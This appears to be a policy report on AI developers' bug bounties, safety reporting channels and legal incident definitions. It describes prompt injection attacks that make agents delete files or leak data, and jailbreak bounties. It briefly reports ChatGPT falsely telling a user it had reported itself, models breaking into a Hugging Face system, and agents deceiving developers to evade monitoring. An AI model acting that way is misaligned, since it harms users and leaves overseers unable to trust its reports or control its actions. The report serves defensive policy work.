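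Google acted on the first pledge within months by extending its rewards programme to attacks specific to generative AI. Royal Hansen, a Google vice president, referred to the pledge at the time in *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI*. The programme's criteria (Google, 2023) excluded copyright complaints because these already had a separate channel. By October 2025, Google had paid more than $430,000 for reports of AI-related problems, according to Kotsovinos and Flynn.

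In 2024, Anthropic announced an invitation-only bounty for jailbreaks and described it as in line with commitments it had signed with other AI companies. In its July 2026 summary, Anthropic connects its outside reporting channels with a G7 code of conduct and with the Trusted Tech Alliance. It cites the Seoul commitments for other safety practices but not for these channels.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can fairly say they kept the White House pledge as written, because each runs a bug bounty that includes AI systems. They have been slower to reward reports of unsafe behaviour. OpenAI opened its safety bounty 32 months after the pledge, and Google still sends most such reports to an unpaid feedback button. Meta and SpaceXAI would have to read "issues" narrowly to argue that a conventional security programme satisfies the Seoul wording.

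The closest thing to a later score is the Summer 2026 Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. For the index, outside experts grade developers' safety practices, including responsible disclosure and bug bounties. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported the grades for the wider category of risk assessment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-. These grades cover much more than reporting channels, so they don't show who kept the promise. Google DeepMind received the same grade as OpenAI and Anthropic even though Google excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme, which suggests that other factors counted heavily.

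### What one company can change

A developer can make reporting easier without an agreement with its rivals. The most useful change would probably be a single public page that accepts any flaw, with staff who pass each report to the right team. OpenAI already does part of this. Its safety and security teams may reroute reports between their two bounty programs, so a researcher who picks the wrong one doesn't have to start again. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they, too, want a clear path for reports to reach their security, privacy, safety and support teams.

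A form could sort many reports with a few questions. FLARE-AI's form begins by asking whether harm has already happened, whether someone could exploit the flaw maliciously, and whether it involves sexual images of children. The last question has to come before the reporter can attach anything. In the consultations, developers asked for a warning when the reporter selects a relevant category, and for a second check before submission. A page for all flaws would also need a safe way to handle biological or chemical material. It could ask for a short description first and let staff request the dangerous details through a more secure channel.

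Such a page would also attract complaints about passwords and payments, but a separate link for account problems would divert some of them. The company could keep its specialist programmes for researchers who already know them, and forward the old addresses to the new page.

An easier step is to use security.txt, a small text file that many websites already keep in a standard place, where a person or a program can look up how to report a security problem. Anthropic's file lists the address of its HackerOne form, links to its disclosure policy and job advertisements, and an expiry date of 31 December 2026. It has no address for safety problems, but the disclosure policy does, below a long list of excluded vulnerabilities.

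The format allows several contact lines, so a developer could add its safety inbox in a few minutes. It has no standard label for safety problems, so the developer would have to explain in a comment what each address is for. Few ordinary users will open such a file, but a chatbot with web access could read it when someone asks how to report harm. The expiry date gives the developer a reason to check that the addresses still work.

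Outsiders can help by keeping lists of reporting systems. The FLARE-AI site has a page that describes 15 of them and when to use each. But whoever keeps a list has to notice every change, such as Anthropic's closure of its old programme, and the company making the change will always know about it first.

Every channel should also send a receipt. Anthropic promises one within three business days for security reports, and it could extend that promise to its safety inboxes. An automated reply alone is not enough. Barton-Cooper received one from xAI after reporting a universal jailbreak in October 2025, and heard nothing more. A useful receipt would include a case number, which Brooks never got, the name of the team responsible, and a date by which a person will have read the report.

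The reporter could then use the case number to check the report's status on a private page. A few statuses would be enough, such as received, reproduced, passed to a team, fixed, or closed with a reason. The page would have to be private because a public list of unfixed jailbreaks would help attackers. Anonymous reporters could also use the page, returning with a random code to answer questions without giving an email address.

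The page would take more work than the receipt because someone has to keep each entry up to date. But if a report is still marked "received" after a month, the researcher has a reason to try reporting the finding another way.

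## Which problems developers' programmes accept

Developers mostly design their programmes for cases in which an attacker harms somebody else. A typical example is prompt injection, in which the attacker plants an instruction in a web page or email and another person's AI agent obeys it. The programmes usually don't cover harmful answers that people get in their own conversations. The pharmacy chatbot's wrong dose involves no attacker, so none of the bounties below would clearly pay for a report of it.

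### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

OpenAI opened a bounty programme on 25 March 2026 for problems that pose a real risk of harm but may not count as security vulnerabilities. It accepts three categories of problem: risks from agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and weaknesses in account and platform integrity.

The agent category includes prompt injections that make an agent do something harmful or leak its user's private information. The attack must work at least 50% of the time. Researchers can also report an agent that does something forbidden on OpenAI's website at scale, or that takes another harmful action, if they can show that the harm is plausible and material. The proprietary information category includes secret details about a model's reasoning that appear in its answers. The integrity category includes problems such as ways to evade a ban or get past controls on automated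 use.

Jailbreaks are out of scope, except in the private campaigns that OpenAI occasionally runs. The examples in the announcement are mild, such as making a model use rude language or give out information that anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI may make case-by-case exceptions for flaws outside the three categories if they open a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A jailbreak that produced dangerous instructions might meet the first condition but fail the second, because developers often can't remove a jailbreak with one specific fix. Researchers can't tell from the announcement how OpenAI would decide.

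Under the programme's rules, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, OpenAI rewards bug fixes and not "requests for general product improvements". An attacker must also be able to abuse the problem. Allan Brooks's delusion would meet neither condition, since OpenAI's eventual remedy was a new model and no attacker was involved.

OpenAI has paid for few reports so far. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counted six, with an average payout over the latest three months of $250, the programme's minimum. SecurityWeek put the maximum at $7,500. The post's author thought the most likely reason for the low number was that OpenAI's systems were already mostly robust. Other possible reasons are that too few researchers know about the programme, or that OpenAI reads its rules narrowly to save money. OpenAI does not explain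 which reports it accepts or rejects, so outsiders can't tell which reason is right.

### Google's AI programme

Google's October 2023 criteria describe four kinds of prompt attack, three of which are in scope. Google accepts prompt injections that the victim cannot see and that change the victim's account or assets. It accepts injections into tools whose answers are used to make decisions that directly affect other users. It also accepts ways of extracting Google's hidden instructions to a model, but only if they contain sensitive information.

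Google excludes reports of using a product to produce forbidden, misleading or false content "in your own session", which covers both jailbreaks and hallucinations. It also excludes harmful answers that are already available online, and problems it already knows about.

Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* kept the same four kinds. In October 2025 Google moved AI reports to a dedicated programme. SecurityWeek reported that the new rules excluded prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues but covered attacks that modify a victim's account or data, many of which start with a prompt injection. At the 2026 DEF CON security conference, two Google employees, Kotheimer and Di Bartolo, described a focus on data theft and "rogue actions" caused by indirect prompt injection in *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*. So an injection seems to count if it makes the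 product leak data or take an action that affects a victim, but not if it only changes what the chatbot writes.

The top reward is $20,000, for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Search or the Gemini app. The same attack on a less prominent product earns up to $15,000.

### Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI

Anthropic's public bounty covers only vulnerabilities in its infrastructure and code. Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations are out of scope, though people can report jailbreaks and other safety issues to its safety inbox. Anthropic also runs a bounty for biological jailbreaks, which doesn't pay for jailbreaks that produce instructions for chemical weapons. Participants must apply, and Anthropic gives those it accepts a set of harmful questions and pays them more if the model's answers are more detailed and accurate.

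It is less clear whether the public bounty covers harmful actions by Anthropic's agents. Claude Code, its programming agent, normally asks the user before it runs a command. The bounty accepts reports of ways to bypass this request, although Anthropic warns that it will probably close many of them as duplicates while it works on a broader fix. But if Claude obeys an instruction hidden in an email and deletes the user's calendar, a triager could treat this as a vulnerability in the product, which is in scope, or as a problem with the model's response, which is not.

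Meta accepts reports about its language models if they demonstrate a privacy or security issue, such as a way to extract training data, and sends other feedback elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) also describes Meta's bounties as limited to these two kinds of issue.

SpaceXAI's rules from early 2026, when the company was still called xAI, direct reports of prompt injections and jailbreaks to a safety inbox and reports of product security flaws to a paid bounty, which requires every report to show a security impact. Much depends on how the company applies such a rule. In December 2024, Willison's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* quoted a researcher who had reported several prompt injection and data leak problems. After weeks of questions, xAI closed them all as "Informational", a rating that earns no payment under the later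 rules.

The table shows where each developer's rules send four kinds of problem.

| Developer | Harmful or false content | Jailbreak | Agent's harmful action | Data leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Report content" form | Private campaigns, by application | Safety bounty; hijacking must work 50% of the time | Safety bounty for hijacked agents and company secrets; security bounty for unauthorised access |
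| Google | Feedback button, or legal form if unlawful | Feedback button | AI bounty, if it affects a victim | AI bounty |
| Anthropic | Safety inbox | Safety inbox; separate programmes for biological and cyber jailbreaks | Public bounty if the code is at fault; otherwise probably the safety inbox | Public bounty, if the infrastructure or code is at fault |
| Meta | Other feedback channels | No clear route | Bounty, if it is a security or privacy issue | Bounty, including for training data |
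| SpaceXAI | Safety inbox | Safety inbox | Safety inbox, if caused by prompt injection | Paid bounty for product flaws; safety inbox if caused by prompt injection |

The same event can belong in two columns. For example, a hijacked agent may both take a harmful action and leak data. Longpre and colleagues found that people had to read the documentation carefully to work out what was in scope, and that the answer was often still ambiguous.

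### A flaw that works 30% of the time

Suppose a researcher finds that an instruction hidden in an email makes an agent delete its owner's files in 30% of attempts.

Google would probably accept the report, because the attack changes a victim's data and the published criteria set no minimum success rate, but it might pay less. Under its older abuse rules, Google offered up to $13,337 for a high-impact attack with high probability and $1,337 for one with low probability. "Probability" depended on factors such as what the attacker needed beforehand and whether the victim would notice, so it isn't clear how the model's success rate would count.

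OpenAI's announcement would exclude the flaw, because 30% is below the minimum. The detailed rules on the programme's page are less strict, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*. They allow "partial or probabilistic exploits if the result is still high impact", provided the researcher can show the result wasn't a fluke. Deleting someone's files might well qualify, but a researcher who had read only the announcement would probably not send the report.

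Anthropic sets no percentage and asks for steps that reproduce the problem. The researcher could try the public bounty, and could use the safety inbox if Anthropic decided the model's response was at fault. Meta might accept the flaw as a security issue. At SpaceXAI, the researcher would report it to the safety inbox as a prompt injection.

A minimum success rate is a poor guide to how much harm a flaw will do, because the harm also depends on how often people encounter the attack. tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026), a post on a software practitioner's blog, calculates that an attack with an 8% success rate would cause 80,000 unauthorised transfers a day in a product that takes a million actions a day. This assumes that every action is exposed to the attack, which is very unlikely.

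A more cautious calculation still gives a worrying result. If people give the agent 5 million tasks a day and one in 100,000 involves the planted email, the agent encounters it 50 times a day. At a 30% success rate, it deletes files 15 times a day, or about 5,500 times a year. A flaw that works 60% of the time but affects only one task in 10 million would cause about 110 deletions a year, yet it passes OpenAI's 50% test.

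Attackers can also try again. If the attempts are independent, sending two emails raises the chance that at least one works from 30% to 51%, and sending ten raises it to 97%.

The best argument for requiring a minimum level of reliability is that unreliable flaws take longer to check. Brown and Jaycox (2024), who worked on the bounty and on policy at Google, explained in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that when staff can't reproduce a problem, they don't know whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the problem happens "about once every hundred times".

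But this argument supports a much lower minimum than 50%. A triager needs 5 attempts for a 97% chance of seeing a flaw that works half the time, and 10 for one that works 30% of the time. A flaw that works 8% of the time takes 42 attempts, and one that works 1% of the time takes about 350. A script could run many of these attempts, although each may take several minutes if the agent has to browse websites.

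A strict cut-off also makes luck matter more. An attack that works half the time has a 41% chance of succeeding fewer than 10 times in 20 attempts. tianpan.co suggests that researchers instead report how many attempts succeeded, out of at least 20, along with the model version, the settings and a record of one success. The developer could then check the rate and pay more for a more reliable attack. This seems better than a fixed minimum, since developers would still consider reports of rare but disastrous actions.

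### The arguments about excluding jailbreaks

Developers' main argument for excluding jailbreaks is that many have no single fix. In the 2024 rules of its security bounty, OpenAI wrote that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". It asked people to report these issues through a feedback form so that its researchers could use the reports to improve the model. Brown and Jaycox wrote that a model may have infinitely many possible jailbreaks, and that stopping them all may be infeasible.

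Even if developers can't stop every jailbreak, they can benefit from reports of them. Thousands of prompts may rely on the same method, and the class-wide defences that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe could block many of them at once. Developers can't rule out every variation of a prompt injection either, though they can usually make an attack less likely to succeed. OpenAI and Google still pay for reports of prompt injections, so the lack of a complete fix can't be the whole reason for excluding jailbreaks.

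Google has a better reason for treating jailbreaks differently. Brown and Jaycox pointed out that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact hard to assess. If someone tricks a chatbot into insulting them, nobody else is worse off. But this reasoning fails for instructions that help someone build a weapon, because the victims are not in the conversation.

Developers also worry that trivial reports will swamp serious ones. Meta's bug bounty programme received nearly 10,000 reports in 2024 and paid for nearly 600, so about 94% earned nothing (*Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024*, 2025). Most of the programme concerns ordinary security, where the rules are clearer than they would be for jailbreaks.

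Google's early experience was less discouraging. It received more than 140 reports about generative AI in the programme's first year, and about one in six led a product team to make a change, roughly the same rate as in Google's wider bounty programme. But Google had excluded jailbreaks, so these figures don't show what would happen if it accepted them. People who now post jailbreaks on social media would probably submit some on the first day a bounty accepted them.

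Finally, a programme that pays needs clear rules about who gets the money. Google rewards the first person to report a problem, and Brown and Jaycox found it hard to say when two jailbreaks are duplicates. If two researchers use different wording but the same method, Google would have to decide whether to pay once or twice. If it paid for every wording, one person could submit fifty versions of the same jailbreak.

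Some programmes have found workable rules. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got answers to all ten of its biological and chemical safety questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. 0DIN, a bounty run by Mozilla, accepts jailbreaks and grades them from low to high severity. Anthropic has drafted a scale for grading cyber jailbreaks. OpenAI's rule is especially clear because it depends on a fixed list of questions, but no such list could settle how much to pay for a conversation that slowly encourages a delusion.

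A developer can also accept a report without paying for it. Anthropic accepts such reports by email and runs an unpaid programme, open to anyone, for reporting cyber jailbreaks. Google would say that its feedback buttons, though limited, do the same. Strict rules for rewards are sensible, but they do not justify refusing reports that don't qualify for one.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Anthropic itself has warned that a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on the black market if legitimate channels don't pay well. In 2024, Google proposed, as a compromise, giving selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks. This would pay for their time without requiring a price for each report, and Google hoped the work would teach it how to judge impact and recognise duplicates.

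### Accepting every report and sorting afterwards

Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI, a reporting tool, to accept every flaw, hazard, vulnerability and incident rather than a narrow set of problems. The answers to its opening questions determine which questions follow. The parent who noticed the wrong dose before giving it would answer that no harm had happened yet. If the parent also saw no way to misuse the mistake, the tool would classify it as a hazard, without the parent having to know the term or find a programme that accepts hazards.

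This approach loses fewer real problems simply because they don't fit a category. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the tool must collect more structured information in return. They tried to limit the extra work by requiring only 6 fields and making the rest of the form, up to 30 fields, optional.

The main burden on the developer is the time it takes to read reports. If a triager needs ten minutes to read and close a trivial report, 10,000 extra reports would take about 1,700 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. That seems affordable for a company like Meta, which paid more than $2.3 million in bounties in 2024. But the 80,000 reports a week that ChatGPT's users might send would need more than 330 full-time readers, and serious reports would take much longer than ten minutes each. A developer could reasonably start by accepting every kind of flaw from researchers and using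 software to group the much larger number of reports from ordinary users.

Developers have to sort reports before working through them, or serious reports will wait behind trivial ones. tianpan.co recommends sorting them by what the flaw can do. Reports of a chatbot saying something embarrassing would be separated from reports of one revealing its instructions, showing one customer's data to another, or deleting records. It also recommends limiting how many reports people can submit and publishing a list of problems that will not earn a reward, so that triagers can close obvious cases in seconds.

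The list should make clear that a problem can be worth reporting even if it earns nothing. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* also recommends that developers publish examples of accepted and rejected reports, with the reasons and the amounts paid. Developers would have to leave out anything that could help an attacker, but even a short description would be more informative to researchers than "case by case".

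## How definitions of an incident leave out near misses and gradual harm

Developers decide which reports to reward, but some laws require them to tell an authority about certain incidents. The legal definitions of these incidents affect how developers handle outsiders' reports. A developer that could be fined for not reporting a certain kind of event has good reason to train its triagers to recognise it, ask about it on forms and keep records of it. It has much less reason to record a problem that no law covers.

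An outside report can start a legal deadline. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows only 72 hours. That period runs from when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A researcher's well-documented email could provide enough information for that belief. But neither act specifies whether a developer learns of an email's contents when it arrives or when somebody reads it, so leaving an inbox unread might postpone the deadline.

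### The OECD and EU definitions

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, has the broadest official definitions, which are summarised in The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a report on a December 2025 meeting of 36 experts. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly causes harm, such as injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, human rights violations, or damage to property or the environment. An AI hazard is a situation in which developing or using an AI system could plausibly cause such harm. These definitions impose no duties or deadlines on developers.

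The EU's AI Act uses the narrower term "serious incident". In the text of Article 3(49), as quoted by DLA Piper (2025), this is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
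- serious harm to property or the environment

An indirect causal link is enough, but the harm must have happened. According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, the Commission's draft guidance says an incident or malfunction can be a misclassification, a significant drop in accuracy, downtime or unexpected behaviour. Almost any fault could therefore qualify as a serious incident, but only if it leads to a harm on the list.

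The Act attaches two reporting duties to this definition. One, in Article 73, applies to high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants, and sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days (Jones Walker, 2025). It was due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the postponement formally covers Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, and Article 73 is in a different chapter. Still, a duty to report on high-risk systems probably has little practical effect until the rules that identify those systems apply.

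Article 55 matters more for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic because it covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Their developers must track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes this duty and adds that, according to the Commission, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, as Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

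According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, a voluntary code of practice requires developers who sign it to send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident's severity. They must then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The code also sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. Because the deadlines are so short, developers will often send the first report before anyone has proved the cause, so later reports include a root cause analysis.

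The code is unusually helpful to outsiders. Signatories must look for serious incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases, and must give users and other third parties clear channels for reporting them. They must keep the records for at least five years. But these measures cover only serious incidents, so a developer could follow them and still have no process for handling hazards. In an assessment citing material up to October 2025, the institute found no information on frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

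### The California and New York definitions

SB 53 applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A critical safety incident is any of the following:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
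- harm results from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk"

The deception does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. All of the harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evades the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder,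 assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Information that is already public in a similar form does not count.

The New York State Legislature copied both definitions almost word for word. Its main change was the shorter deadline, which Pozza, Scott and White called one of the act's marked departures from California's law in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, both states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

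### Three cases under each definition

The table applies these definitions to three cases. In the first, a chatbot feeds a user's delusion, as ChatGPT did with Allan Brooks, but nobody suffers a physical injury. In the second, a researcher finds a universal jailbreak, and there is no sign that anyone has used it to do harm. In the third, an agent enters another organisation's computer system without permission, but its operator stops it before it does any damage. The bottom row uses a definition that Wei and Heim proposed for research and that has no legal force.

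| Definition | Delusion without physical injury | Universal jailbreak with no known use | Agent stopped before damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Incident, if it harmed the user's health | Hazard | Hazard, or an incident if the entry itself violated someone's rights |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident only if the harm to health is serious | Not a serious incident | Usually not, unless the entry breached fundamental rights obligations |
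| EU code of practice | As under the Act | Not a serious incident | Probably reportable if the breach is serious |
| California, SB 53 | Not a critical safety incident | Not a critical safety incident | Only if the agent deceived its developer and showed increased catastrophic risk |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California |
| Wei and Heim | Incident (harm event) | Flaw, not an incident | Incident (near miss) |

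The delusion comes closest to qualifying in the EU, where the test is harm to health and the wording is not limited to physical injury. A user who needed hospital treatment for psychosis would have a good argument that the harm was serious, while someone who recovered after three weeks would have a weaker one. The developer could also dispute the cause, since some people who become delusional while using a chatbot would have become ill anyway. The phrase "directly or indirectly" still requires some causal link, which a triager would have trouble establishing from a single email.

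Brooks's delusion clearly does not meet the definition of an incident in California or New York. Nobody suffered a bodily injury, and although ChatGPT falsely told Brooks that it had reported itself, it did not deceive OpenAI.

Many such cases would not change the result. Suppose a chatbot contributes to the serious injury of 60 people over a year by encouraging their delusions. That is more than 50 people, but 60 separate conversations are probably not a single incident. A lawyer might argue that they count as one if they all followed from one bad update. Even then, encouraging a delusion isn't helping with a weapon, committing one of the listed crimes or evading control. Some injuries might count individually as loss of control, which SB 53 does not define, but that would be a strained way to describe a chatbot doing what its training encouraged.

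Gradual harm is also hard to report on a form designed for a single event. California's reporting system must collect the date of the incident, which is difficult to give for a conversation that became harmful over 300 hours.

The universal jailbreak doesn't meet any binding definition of an incident because no harm has followed. It might still matter under SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The jailbreak could create such a risk if it lets people get expert-level help with a biological weapon. But the developer doesn't have to report it as an incident until someone uses it and the harm occurs, and by then the report would mostly help explain that harm.

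"No known use" may also mean only that nobody has checked. A developer that receives a jailbreak report could search its records for similar prompts and might find that someone had used the jailbreak months earlier, but none of these incident definitions requires that search.

An AI agent that breaks into a computer system is the hardest case. In California and New York, the break-in is reportable only under the deception category, for example if the agent hid its activity from the developer's monitoring and this showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. A break-in that the agent did not hide would not qualify, which is odd because the system's owners would be just as worried either way.

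Under the EU rules, whether an incident must be reported depends on how serious the breach is and whether it exposed personal data. It has already been unclear how this applies to real cases. Herbosch argued in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face was reportable, but that future incidents may not be. Hennis suggested in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (2026) that the company had reported more than the Act required. Hennis also wrote in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (2026) that another case, involving a wiki, fell below the Act's threshold, and that OpenAI had no standard of its own for reporting misbehaviour.

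### The argument over near misses

Legal certainty is a good reason to define incidents narrowly, because it is usually easier to establish that someone died than that someone could have died. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for each later one, so the company needs to know in advance what it must report.

Authorities also have limited time. Wei and Heim warn that too low a threshold can fill a reporting system with reports of little use. The agencies that receive AI reports are new to this work, and a single developer could send them thousands of reports of harmless jailbreaks. The Future Society adds that purely mandatory systems can produce poor reports, which companies write to comply with the law rather than to learn.

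Politics is a large part of why SB 53's definition of an incident is narrow. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill, lists changes that the bill's backers had accepted to address opponents' concerns. One limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". Under the enacted text, if a criminal group copies a frontier model's weights, the theft does not count under the category covering model weights until someone is hurt, although a warning would be most useful before then.

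The argument for a broad definition relies mainly on other industries, where near misses greatly outnumber harmful events. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and 82% caused none. They also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. At that ratio, an authority that received reports only of harmful events would learn of about one event in 300. Other research they cite suggests that reducing near misses can reduce harmful events.

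It isn't clear how well these figures transfer to AI. When a nurse notices the wrong drug just before giving it, the error has the same cause as one that nobody catches, so the near miss is very informative. The same is true when an agent enters a system and only luck or a quick operator stops it before it does harm. But a jailbreak that makes a chatbot swear is probably weak evidence of whether the same model will help someone make a pathogen. This is a reason to record near misses selectively rather than ignore them.

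Wei and Heim define incidents by their effects, as events that caused real-world harm or could have. They wrote that no consensus definition had emerged as of July 2025, and they did not suggest that their own was ideal or ready for use in practice.

Their definition would also leave out the unused jailbreak, because it is a flaw and no event has happened yet. They think information about flaws may be useful too, but may need separate channels because only experts can discover some flaws. Including near misses is therefore not enough for researchers, who mostly find flaws. The OECD's hazard category covers more of what researchers report.

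The Future Society's experts identified two further disagreements. Some definitions cover only accidents and malfunctions, while others include deliberate misuse of a system that works as intended, such as fraud with a deepfake. Some cover only discrete incidents, while others include diffuse effects on society. The second disagreement matters for delusions because each conversation may look like one person's misfortune, and the pattern appears only when somebody counts the cases.

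Lawmakers need to word any definition carefully, because companies respond to the details. Wei and Heim describe US state laws that required companies to report data breaches but exempted encrypted data. Companies then failed to report breaches in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. In another example, US road safety rules were unclear about which documents carmakers had to hand over. Some manufacturers denied that faults were related to safety, and one later recalled vehicles for the faults it had disputed.

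These examples support clear wording more than broad wording. A clear rule can still cover near misses if it depends on what a system did rather than on the harm that followed. California's deception category already works roughly this way, although people could easily disagree about what counts as "materially increased catastrophic risk." A simpler rule might cover any agent that gains access to a system its user or developer had no right to enter. A triager could apply that rule without estimating what would have happened if nobody had stopped the agent.

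### A narrow class to report and a broad class to count

The two sides disagree less if lawmakers stop using one definition for every purpose. The Future Society recommends a broad definition of an incident, with mandatory reporting for severe incidents and voluntary channels for near misses and early warnings. Its recommendations drew notable support at the meeting but not consensus.

Having two tiers also helps with a conflict Wei and Heim describe between reporting systems that hold companies responsible for harm and those that help people learn from mistakes. One system rarely does both well, because people who fear punishment are less willing to admit mistakes. With two tiers, penalties could apply to the narrow class while the broad class served mainly for learning.

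However, the voluntary part could easily fail. The best-known successful voluntary system is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the US aviation regulator and which has received more than 2 million reports since 1975. It removes names from reports, and with some exceptions the regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone. US railways copied the system, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, since they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information.

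A stronger version would make the broad tier compulsory but keep the work light. The developer would log every credible flaw, near miss and harm, whether an employee or an outsider reported it, and periodically send the totals to an authority. It would not have to investigate each entry by a deadline or file a separate report on it. The authority could ask for details if a number looked worrying.

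Under this system, the unused jailbreak would have a log entry listing the model version, the kind of harmful help it unlocks and the date of the report. If the developer later found that someone had used it to cause serious harm, the entry would move to the narrow class and a deadline would start. The log would list the stopped agent as a near miss, unless lawmakers decided that every case of unauthorised access was serious enough to report. The entry for the delusion would have start and end dates instead of a single date.

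The log would be most useful for gradual harm. Suppose a developer receives 400 credible reports of delusions in January, updates its model, and receives 1,200 in April. Each report might fall below the threshold for a serious incident, but the total has tripled, and somebody should ask whether the update is responsible. OpenAI's leaders noticed something similar by chance in March 2025, when they began receiving puzzling emails from users around the same time. With a log, noticing such a pattern would depend less on who received the messages.

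Authorities can already question developers without a log. Mätzler reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. But an authority has to know roughly what to ask about, and it may learn of a near miss only if the developer or a journalist makes it public.

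Developers would have reason to object to keeping a log, because someone who sued over a delusion could use it to show that the company had known of hundreds of similar cases. Wei and Heim note that companies that fear this may deliberately keep fewer records. They cite a survey of healthcare providers in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. But withholding all records from courts would deprive injured people of evidence. A compromise would protect the developer's own analysis of an entry while leaving the original report and transcript available to a court.

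The totals could also mislead people, because a developer with a good reporting page and patient staff would log more problems than one whose users gave up, and might look less safe. The totals should therefore appear alongside the number of users, the number of outside reports received and the share of those reports that a person had read. An authority could also check a random sample of the reports that the developer left out of the totals, which would discourage companies from classifying every awkward report as a product complaint.

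## Who reads the reports and how long they take

A report that reaches the right channel and follows its rules still has to wait for someone to read it. Developers publish very little about this stage. Most of the evidence comes from people who reported problems and described how long they waited, but simple arithmetic also shows how quickly a queue can become unmanageable.

### What a triager does

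When someone reports that the pharmacy chatbot sometimes gives the adult dose for a child, the triager first searches earlier reports for duplicates. These can be hard to spot because two people may describe the same fault in quite different words. A duplicate is still worth counting because it shows that more than one person has run into the problem. But if a triager wrongly rejected the first report, a colleague who matches later reports to it will reject those too.

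The triager then tries to reproduce the problem and judges its severity. Severity depends on how bad the harm could be, how many people are exposed to it and whether an attacker could cause it deliberately. A wrong dose is more urgent than a wrong opening time, even if the chatbot makes both mistakes equally often.

After that, someone has to find the team that can fix the fault. The dose might come from the model, from the pharmacy's instructions to it, or from a web page the chatbot consulted, and different people are responsible for each. Finally, the triager tells the reporter what the company found and what it will do. This step is the easiest to skip, because the company can fix the problem without it.

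### What missing details cost

Missing details slow down most of this work, especially reproduction. Suppose the report doesn't say which model the chatbot uses or how the user reached it, and the developer offers three models, each available through its website, its programming interface and other companies' products. The triager then has nine combinations to try. If the fault appears in 1 of every 50 attempts, the triager needs 149 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. Testing all nine combinations that thoroughly would take 1,341 attempts. The triager could ask for the missing details, but the answer may take days, and an anonymous reporter may never see the question. Without the user's location, the triager may not know whether the legal team needs to see the report.

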